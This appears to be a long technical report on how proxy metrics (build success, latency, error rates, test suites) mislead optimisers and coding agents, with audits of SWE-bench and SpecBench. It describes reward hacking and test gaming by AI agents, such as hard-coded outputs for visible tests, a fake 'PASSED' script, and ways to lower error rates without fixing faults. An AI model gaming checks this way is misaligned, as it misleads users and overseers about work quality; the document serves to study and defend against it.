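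A patch that changes nothing would also build and count as valid. The agents' most common fault was similar. They wrote rules that handled the example in the issue report but left related programs as slow as before. The test figure is harder to interpret, because the tests compare output with an exact expected text and rejected some good patches. Newer models have replaced all four and would probably do better on the tests, but the build rate was already close to its maximum.

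Because 227 of the 228 patches built, build success gives almost no information about whether a patch matches the human one. Removing the one patch that failed to build raises the share that match from 23.7% (54 of 228) to 23.8% (54 of 227). If only half the patches had built, including all 54 that match, removing the failures would have doubled the share to 47%.

Build success works best as a *gate*, a check that candidates must pass but that adds nothing to their score. The gate is most useful when many candidates fail to compile, such as when a weak model writes them or a search mutates programs at random, because those that fail don't need to be tested. It is worth keeping even when nearly everything builds, since it takes little compute and agents sometimes submit code they never compiled. Build success is a poor choice for the score itself because an optimiser can reach 100% by submitting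 empty patches.

### Latency and the users who give up

Latency is closer to what users experience, but a timer usually records only the people who wait for loading to finish. Suppose 100 people try to open a page. At first, 90 of them load it in 1 second and the other 10, on slow connections, give up. After a change, the 90 load it in 0.8 seconds and the other 10 succeed in 8 seconds. The recorded mean rises from 1 second to (90 × 0.8 + 10 × 8)/100 = 1.52 seconds, even though the change helped all 100 people.

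| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who load the page | 90 | 100 |
| Mean time among them | 1.0 s | 1.52 s |
| Median time among them | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| 95th percentile among them | 1.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Share of all 100 who load it within 2 s | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all 100 who load it within 10 s | 90% | 100% |

The change leaves everybody better off, but an optimiser told to reduce mean latency would reject it. The optimiser would also accept the reverse change, a 5-second timeout that cuts off the slowest 10 people, because it would lower the new version's mean from 1.52 seconds to 0.8. The 95th percentile, which engineers often watch to protect slow users, worsens even more than the mean does. The median improves, but it would improve just as much if the 10 had gone on failing.

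One fix is to include every attempt in the mean and count each abandoned one as taking a fixed time T. The mean before the change is then 0.9 + 0.1 × T, so the change counts as an improvement if T is more than 6.2 seconds. If T is at least as long as the slowest successful load, turning a failure into a success cannot raise the mean.

In *Page Weight Matters*, Chris Zacharias, a former YouTube web developer, describes cutting the video page from as much as 1.2 megabytes to 98 kilobytes and offering the light version to a fraction of visitors, who could opt in. After a week, average latency had gone up. Zacharias was about to abandon the project when a colleague plotted the data by region and found a disproportionate rise in traffic from places such as Southeast Asia, South America, Africa and Siberia. The light page took over two minutes to load there, but Zacharias estimated that the old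 one had taken more than twenty minutes, so people had not been using the site at all.

The trial was not randomised, and word of the light page spread during the week, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from people the old page had shut out. Zacharias also gives no overall latency figures. The case does show a limit of the repair with T, because people who had stopped trying left no failed attempts in the old logs to penalise. Comparing latency within each region, as the colleague did, avoids the problem as long as the mix of connections within a region stays about the same.

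A timer can also measure a part of the system that nobody is waiting for. Suppose a page fetches search results and recommendations at the same time, and the results take 2 seconds and the recommendations 1 second. Cutting the recommendations to 0.2 seconds lowers the average fetch time from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds, but the page still takes 2 seconds. Kennelly warns that, in general, speeding up a task doesn't shorten the total wait if the task is off the critical path, the chain of steps that determines that wait.

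### Whether faster is better for users

Latency still matters. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google deliberately slowed web search for randomly selected users. A 100-millisecond delay reduced daily searches per user by 0.20%, and a 400-millisecond delay reduced them by 0.59%. The report lists no effect for a 50-millisecond delay. The loss from the 400-millisecond delay grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. Over the five weeks after Google removed that delay, those users still searched 0.21% less than the comparison group.

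Brutlag treats more searches as a sign of more satisfied users. That would be doubtful if the results had differed too, because people also search again when the first results are bad. Here only the delay differed between the groups, so the drop in searches most likely means that waiting discouraged people from searching. The effects are small, though, and an optimiser that trims 20 milliseconds from a page may produce no detectable benefit.

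*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies that run the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. In 324,029 conversations, each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of a little over one in five. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. The votes did not reflect the drop, and could not have when both answers were slow, because visitors were only comparing one answer with the other.

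The same website sometimes answered a repeated question with a stored answer, which appeared all at once instead of gradually. Storing answers reduces latency, but voters favoured the stored answers less often. Across 265 texts, the identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Because the words were the same, the lost votes aren't evidence that users got worse information. A team that optimises latency and checks the result with votes can therefore see latency improve and votes fall for reasons unrelated to the answer's content.

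Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found something similar in an experiment with 240 people. Participants whose answers began after 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than participants who waited longer did, and many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay did not change how they used the assistant. But because they had set tasks to complete, the experiment could hardly show whether waiting drives people away, as studies of real use find it does.

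### Error rates and their denominators

An error rate is usually the fraction of all requests that fail, so users who make more requests count for more. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) examined this measure for Google's office products, such as Gmail and Drive. In one large group of users, the most active 1% made 62% of all requests. The error rate therefore mostly reflected their experience, and a failure that affected only the other 99% would have looked small.

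People can also make fewer requests during a failure, which raises the success rate. Suppose a user makes 100 requests an hour while a service works for three hours, then checks it 10 times an hour during a three-hour outage. That makes 300 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 91% for a service that was down half the time. Automatic retries can lower the rate instead. Hauer and colleagues describe a customer with more than 100,000 users whose success rate in Gmail fell sharply because an outside program kept retrying a failed synchronisation for a handful of users, who could still read their email.

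Google's contract for these products counted the service as down when more than 5% of requests failed, so a 5.1% failure rate counted the same as 99%, and 5% the same as almost none. Sending automatic test requests at regular intervals avoids the effects of user behaviour, but Google's engineers tried for years to make such requests resemble real use and did not fully succeed. In one Gmail outage, only attachments failed, so a test that never opened an attachment would have passed.

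Hauer and colleagues propose counting time instead. After a successful request, the service counts as up for that user until the next request. After a failed one, it counts as down. Summing over all users gives

user-uptime = total uptime / (total uptime + total downtime)

The success rate of requests can differ a lot from uptime. In an illustration by Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, the same events give a success rate of 66.7% and an uptime of 25%.

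User-uptime also has a survivor problem. It ignores any gap between requests longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail, to exclude people who are asleep or on holiday. As a result, someone who gives up for the day after a failed request adds no downtime. A team that optimises this measure would also have to count the people who leave after a failure.

The choice of denominator also matters for costs. Kennelly describes a data-processing system at Google that learned to skip fields it did not need. In an invented example, a job that reads 80 gigabytes has a fixed cost of 20 plus 1 per gigabyte read, so it costs 100, or 1.25 per gigabyte. If it can skip half the data, it costs 60, or 1.50 per gigabyte. An optimiser set to reduce the cost per gigabyte would reject this change, even though it cuts the total cost by 40%.

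### Failures that monitors do not register

Error rates leave out some failures because monitoring doesn't detect them. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) use the title term for cases where a system appears unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to its own monitoring. They describe incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which customers' virtual machines had severe network problems, but the monitor still reported them as healthy. It relied on regular "heartbeat" signals from each machine, which travelled through a program on the same physical host and never used the broken network connection. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

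Averaging over components can hide a failure too. Suppose a data centre has 100 central switches, one of which silently drops some packets, and a request needs answers from 200 servers, each reached through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that the request crosses the bad switch at least once is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. A dashboard would show 99% of switches working while most requests were at risk of delay. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what applications do, such as the time a message takes to travel from server to server, but they accept that a cloud provider cannot monitor everything its customers care about.

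Besides turning off the error log, an optimiser can lower the error rate without fixing a fault in ways that look more like ordinary engineering:

- Return an empty or default result with a success code when something goes wrong.
- Relabel server errors as user errors, if the rate leaves those out.
- Lengthen timeouts, so that people leave before the request officially fails.
- Add requests that always succeed. If 50 of 1,000 requests fail, adding 9,000 health checks reduces the rate from 5% to 0.5%.
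- Refuse difficult requests before the count begins, or remove the feature that produces them.

The same gap appears in training if the reward excludes attempts that end in an invalid tool call. Even a real reduction in errors may do little for users. In the hypothetical coding assistant, 4,000 of 10,000 sessions end with the task unfinished. If 100 of those ended in a logged error, eliminating every error could raise completion from 60% to at most 61%.

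### Agents' performance fixes

Coding agents already send open-source projects many changes that are meant to make software faster. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 of these, and project members had merged 57% of those they had decided on. To find out whether merged changes worked, the researchers rebuilt 30 of them and ran the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes. A change *delivered* if it cut the median running time by at least 5% at the largest size, with a statistically clear difference, and reached any speed-up stated in its description.

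Eighteen of the 30 changes achieved the claimed speedup. Three were faster but by less than claimed, six showed no clear gain and three were slower. The sample included only changes that came with tests and could be run in isolation. This favours small optimisations whose gains easily disappear, so the failure rate among all merged changes may be lower.

The accompanying tests would not have caught the failures. They ran on the old code in 28 of the 30 cases, passing in 17 and failing for a performance reason in only two. In a change proposed for the build tool rsbuild, a test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds, so the operation could have become 2,000 times slower without failing the test.

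Some changes made programs faster by making them do less. Fourteen of the 30 merged changes altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. A separate rerun of rejected changes gave clearer examples. One change made a tool for controlling web browsers 1.19 times as fast, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page. Another changed a program that shows a terminal in a browser. It cut screen updates by 75% when output came in bursts, but the display froze for four seconds when output was steady. An optimiser scored on speed or on the number of updates would have kept both changes.

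The result also depends on what the benchmark runs. One merged change replaced a linear search with a binary search in a Java library. The binary search was 9% slower on the four keys in the change's own test, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. It also failed to find a key if the keys were inserted in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

People often skip the measurement as well. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by humans. Among the changes that came with some evidence for the claimed improvement, only 50.9% of the agents' and 52.4% of the humans' included a performance figure. Overall, agents relied on benchmarks less often than humans did, but the difference had disappeared by June 2026.

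Passing a speed test is evidence of an improvement only if the old code fails the test, and even then later changes may undo much of the gain without failing it. Qi and colleagues describe a change to the scheduling service Cal.com that reportedly cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test for this change, as submitted, allowed 2 seconds. The old code would fail it, but an optimiser could later make the new code ten times slower and the test would still pass.

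## Checking a test suite before using it as the objective

Tests run the program and check its behaviour, so they are closer to measuring the user outcome than build success or speed is. They are still subject to two kinds of error. A *false positive* is incorrect work that passes, such as a date parser that crashes on leap days when no test uses one. A *false negative* is correct work that fails, perhaps because the tests call a function by a name that the task never mentioned. A team can measure both before an optimiser uses the suite.

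### How the two errors combine

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches (sets of changes to the code), of which 300 are right. The tests accept 98% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones, so 294 right patches and 140 wrong ones pass. The pass rate is 43.4%, and only 294 of the 434 passing patches, or 68%, are right. If π is the share of patches that are right, t the share of right patches that pass and f the share of wrong patches that pass, then

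share of passing patches that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This share falls quickly as right patches become rarer, even though the tests stay the same.

| Patches that are right | Patches that pass | Passing patches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.0% | 83% |
| 30% | 43.4% | 68% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 35% |
| 5% | 23.9% | 21% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 5% |

A passing patch is therefore least likely to be correct on hard tasks, where few attempts succeed. This is hard to see from the pass rate, which only drops from 27.8% to 20.8% when the share of correct patches drops from 10% to 1%.

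Reducing false positives is the most effective way to make a pass trustworthy. If 30% of patches are correct, cutting the false positive rate f from 20% to 5% raises the share of passing patches that are correct from 68% to 89%, while accepting every correct patch would barely change that share. False negatives discard correct patches and favour candidates that happen to solve a task the way the test writer did.

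Published error rates are easy to confuse because they use different denominators. In the example, 20% of wrong patches pass, but 32% of passing patches are wrong. Some audits instead report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong patch, which can be much larger than either.

### What maintainers would merge

Much of the evidence on test errors comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a real bug report and the code from before the fix. To succeed, the agent's patch must pass hidden tests, which come mostly from the pull request (the proposed change) that fixed the bug. The human fix is called the *reference patch*.

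In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the projects would accept the patches that pass the tests. Two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the tasks. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The patches came from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

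Maintainers can also disagree about good work, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance counts as 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%.

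The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. The tests overstate acceptance even at the low end of that range.

The maintainers rejected some patches mainly for not fixing the reported problem, some for breaking other code, and some for fixing the problem with code that was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches passed without fixing the problem. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

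These tests were never meant to check style, so passing a patch with poor style is not really a test error. But even when METR also counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about the last details does not explain the gap.

METR treated every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task, but METR did not choose the patches at random.

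The study has other limits, most of which METR points out. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result does not show that models cannot write mergeable patches. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change, although they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. They also ignored missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced it.

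METR also found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but this evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release, and in scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Two audits of public benchmarks

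METR's small check suggests that false negatives are rare, but they are common among the tasks that models keep failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

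One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution that implements the same function under another name fails on the import, before any test checks its behaviour. One of the wide cases comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three bugs in a function, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

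The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of all 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the other tasks that few or no systems solved. They meant their judgements to be strict enough to give an upper bound, which suggests that a quick review can easily miss these flaws.

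A high pass rate on flawed tasks can reflect memory more than skill, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter.

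OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that take longer to solve, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. The company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

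Most of the defects lead to false negatives. These defects are overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out something the tests require, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests lead to false positives because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both could have missed defects there.

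In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones. Another 141 had tests that required something the task description did not state. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits.

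Their check for false negatives is worth copying. After one engineer corrected a task description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the corrected description alone. The correction went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If a competent person follows the description and fails, either the description or the tests need more work.

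### Finding wrong patches that pass

False positives, wrong patches that pass the tests, are harder to find by reading. Dan and colleagues classed only 34 of the original 731 tasks as having insufficient tests, and the audit that looked for such gaps compared documents without running any code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to produce such patches for 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark and succeeded on 23. One was supposed to be a program that rewrites database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

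In the basic form of the attack, a model receives the task and its tests and writes up to three patches that should pass without solving the problem. The auditor runs them and sets aside any whose changes match the reference patch. A second model then writes a short program that runs each remaining patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counts as an exploit only if it passes the tests and gives a different result from the reference on at least one input.

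This comparison matters because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct fix. When the attacker could not see any of the reference patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix.

The result also depends on which model attacks the suite. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 58%. A team should therefore attack its suite with a model at least as strong as the one it plans to optimise. Some of these exploits may be legitimate solutions, because a patch can differ from the reference on an input the task never mentions. If only inputs stated in the task count, the rates fall to 8% and 22%.

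Attacks show what a test suite permits, which may be far worse than what agents normally submit. Rajan therefore also checked existing training data. Developers trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, on 5,016 recorded attempts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer from the fix on a case that the task described.

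That 19.4% is an upper limit on the wrong fixes among these attempts, because some differences do no harm. A model that reviewed the cases classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong and about 10% as harmless, such as results in a different order. It left the other differences unclassified. With a second model's review added, the wrong share was 6.4% if both models had to classify a fix as wrong and 10.5% if only one did. No person labelled the cases. The wrong fixes included a patch that skipped the path used in the test and a login component that had lost some of its security checks. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the description more closely than the reference did, so the reference is not always the best guide to what the user asked for.

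*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger estimate. Agents wrote new tests for 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and 34.4% of the attempts failed at least one new test that the reference passed. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where the sample was only 28 passing attempts.

Estimates of how often the benchmark DeepSWE accepts wrong patches depend heavily on the standard for calling a patch wrong. Its maker, Datacurve, used a language model as judge and reported that the tests accepted wrong work 0.3% of the time, according to VentureBeat. For the rival SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve reported 8.5% wrong acceptances and 24% wrong rejections. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE. Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches and found that 40% differed from the reference on a stated requirement, but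 only 12 (0.9%) were still judged wrong after two further model reviews and a strict final review.

These audits covered different models and attempts, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the 40% and the 43.5% are close enough that the auditors may have found much the same differences and disagreed about which ones matter. For example, a list-reversing function that fails when a list is assigned to itself violates a requirement as written, though most users would never notice. A team should write down what counts as wrong before the audit and report the differences it dismissed as well as those it confirmed.

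### Adding tests without rejecting right work

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes, someone has to write a test that rejects it, and the new test can easily reject correct patches too. In Rajan's study, a model wrote repair tests, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Using such a test as a reward would penalise every correct solution.

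Running each new test on the reference patch catches these mistakes with very little effort. The team should also run it on the wrong patch that prompted it, because a test that both patches pass does not rule out the wrong one. Asking a model whether the test works is not enough. In 61 cases where a model judge said a test would block an exploit and running the test could check this, the judge was wrong 30 times.

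The expected results in a new test should come from the task description. A test based only on the reference patch may require an arbitrary choice, such as the wording of an error message, while a test based only on the description may expect the wrong result. Yao and colleagues use both sources. An agent writes the test from the description and keeps it only if the reference patch passes. A second agent then checks that the description requires the tested behaviour.

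Looking at actual attempts before writing tests also helps. On three of the five benchmarks, tests that an agent wrote after studying only the tasks caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. Auditing a few random attempts per task and running the resulting tests on all the others raised this to 72.4%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost. However, about half the attempts this method rejected had passed the full audit, mainly because some task descriptions were ambiguous, so tests found this way need another review before they become part of a reward.

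All of this assumes that the reference patch passes in the team's own environment, but often it doesn't. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the environments for SWE-bench Verified tasks from nine projects. The reference patch passed on 293 of 304 tasks from Django and SymPy, but on only 78 of 106 from the other seven projects. An optimiser would learn nothing useful from those 28 failing tasks, because even the correct fix earns no reward on them.

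### How much error training can tolerate

If errors strike at random, training can tolerate quite a lot of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse reinforcement learning that standardises rewards within each group, including the division by the standard deviation σ that Cursor leaves out. If A is the standardised reward, then

E[A | right] − E[A | wrong] = J/σ, where J = t − f

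In the worked example, J is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. As long as J is above zero, correct attempts score higher than wrong ones on average, and training makes wrong attempts rarer. In this theoretical model, the test suite's errors then slow learning but don't change where it ends up. At J = 0 the system being trained learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the test results used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, average performance stayed within one percentage point of training without errors. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial from 40%. The uncertainty is wide enough that the loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

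Real test suites, however, tend to err consistently rather than at random. A suite with no leap-day test accepts the same faulty date parser every time, so the error never averages out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors by building them into a checker for arithmetic answers. False negatives mostly delayed training, because the model learned to avoid the format the checker rejected. False positives could do lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model improved for a while and then stalled. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. This collapse could happen even if the false-positive rate was very low at the start, and the overall error rate did not predict which outcome followed.

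Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found less harm from the natural errors of a real test suite. The experiment trained small models on the same programming tasks with either about three tests per task or about 105. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks when trained with the weaker tests, and the data made a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The weaker tests were still inaccurate, and about half of the 2,821 passes they wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. Models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak, or 400 steps too few, for these flaws to matter, and agents under stronger optimisation pressure can behave differently.

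Zhang also shows that a check that takes little compute can identify the tasks where the small test suite is weak. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the small suite but failed the large one. These counts correlated at 0.80 with the amount of incorrect work later rewarded on each task.

### A procedure and a threshold

None of these studies establishes a safe error rate, so the 20% limit in the last step is a judgement.

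1. Run the reference patch several times, and run an empty patch, in a clean copy of the environment that the agent has not touched. Repair or drop any task on which the reference ever fails or the empty patch passes. The clean copy matters because, as Dan and colleagues found, an agent could get full marks in the original set-up by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED".
2. Draw about 200 patches at random from the model to be optimised, at most one per task, before looking at the test results. Have people judge whether each patch does what the description asks, and mix in some human patches that a project has already merged, to see how often the reviewers reject good work. Comparing each patch with the reference on a dozen inputs first shows reviewers where to look. This cost Rajan about five cents per patch.
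3. Count the right patches that the tests reject and the wrong patches that they accept, and divide each count by the total number of right or wrong patches. If the sample contains few right patches, ask engineers to write more solutions from the descriptions alone.
4. Attack the tasks with a strong model. For every wrong patch that passes, add a test that rejects it and accepts the reference, then attack again.
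5. Keep a task out of the reward while any known shortcut still passes, however rarely the model uses it now. Bar the whole suite if the upper end of the 95% interval for either error rate is above 20%, the highest rate at which Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point. Since they tested random errors, this is a ceiling and not a target. A suite that accepts 10 of 100 wrong patches would qualify, with an upper end of about 17%. The suite in the worked example would accept about 28 of the 140 wrong patches in a sample of 200, which puts the upper end at about 27%, so it should not serve as a reward until somebody has strengthened its tests.

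## What happens when agents are optimised to pass tests

An audit shows how a test suite handles the patches that agents write today. An optimiser that selects for passing patches may soon produce different ones. Training a model on a faulty suite may also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

### Single features and their combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programs work when an agent has built them to pass a known set of tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification and some starter code. The programs range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

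The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of these checks one feature. *Held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, combine the features. In a database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. The result for each run is the difference between two pass rates:

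gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Every agent came close to passing all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points.

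Larger programs had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, grew by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size explains only about a fifth of the variation and cannot predict the gap on a particular task.

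### Three ways to search

Each agent worked inside an outer loop that selected which version of the program to develop next. *Linear* search improves one program step by step and returns the last version. *Autoresearch*, the loop described at the start, also produces a single sequence of versions but returns the one with the best visible score. *AIDE* builds a tree of versions, repeatedly selecting the most promising one and drafting, debugging or improving from there.

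No strategy was best for every agent. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and did better with the other two. Claude Code's gap was about the same with all three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy matters less than the choice of model.

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, even in longer searches. It grew late in the run for Codex and Claude Code but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The worst gaps persisted and often widened.

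The gap between the visible and held-out scores can widen even as the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% while the held-out score rises from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, but users get a better program. A team has to track the held-out score itself to find out whether more search hurts users.

In one run on the C compiler task, the search made things worse. AIDE had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It then selected a program that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

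An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, tested agents on speeding up GPU code. The agent's score was the speed of one piece of code in isolation, and the real measure was the training speed of a full model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with an improved score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. Some of these failures may not involve gaming, since code that really is faster may not speed up training if most of the training time is spent on other operations.

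### Lack of skill or gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference in pass rates between the visible and held-out tests a "reward hacking gap". They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets, and one that passes only the visible tests has raised its score without reaching the goal. The gap shows that the program is defective, but it doesn't show why, because an agent that worked honestly and could not get the features to work together would produce the same gap.

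Part of a gap can arise without any gaming, because a held-out test may need several features to work at once. Suppose each feature works in 97% of the situations a test might cover, and a held-out test needs five features. If the faults are independent, the test passes with probability 0.97⁵, or 86%, which is 11 points lower than for a single feature. This effect cannot explain gaps of 50 points, but it makes a small gap weak evidence of gaming.

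Several of the study's results suggest that the agents lacked skill. Models that scored lower on the knowledge exam MMLU had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, even though their visible scores were about the same as those of stronger models. When the researchers inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature with no way to pass information between the parts. One database built like this passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues agree that this is not deliberate hacking, but they attribute it to optimising against checks of individual features, which gave the agent no reason to build the shared parts.

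They tested this explanation by adding combinations to the visible tests while keeping the held-out tests the same. If missing feedback were the only cause, the gap should have shrunk on most tasks. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop is about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Missing feedback therefore explains some of the gaps, but in many other cases the combinations were probably just hard to get right.

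A compiler that nobody had optimised on SpecBench also did worse on the held-out compiler tests, passing 83.3% of them compared with 97.8% of the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs that checks only valid programs. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like an ordinary omission in that collection. The held-out tests also do not always just combine visible features, since 61 of the 299 held-out compiler tests check for error detection.

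Users get a broken program whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A stronger model helps if the agent lacked skill, while better tests help if it lacked feedback. If the agent exploited the tests deliberately, a stronger model may find more exploits. Three experiments could help to tell these causes apart:

- **New tests of single features.** SpecBench's held-out tests are both unseen and harder than the visible ones. An agent that fitted its program to the visible tests would also fail new tests that are just as easy. An agent that lacked skill would pass those and fail only the combinations.
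- **Runs without visible tests.** If the same model writes a better program from the specification alone, then optimising against the tests did harm.
- **A chance to repair.** Researchers could show the agent a few failed combinations and check whether its repairs also fix other combinations it has not seen. If they do, the agent had the skill but lacked the feedback.

### Training on tests that accept wrong work

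The SpecBench agents searched for better programs, but their models did not change. Training a model on a faulty test suite could do more lasting damage, because it repeatedly rewards the same mistakes. In the comparison of weak and strong test suites introduced in the previous section, Zhang examines this risk using errors that occur naturally in a widely used suite.

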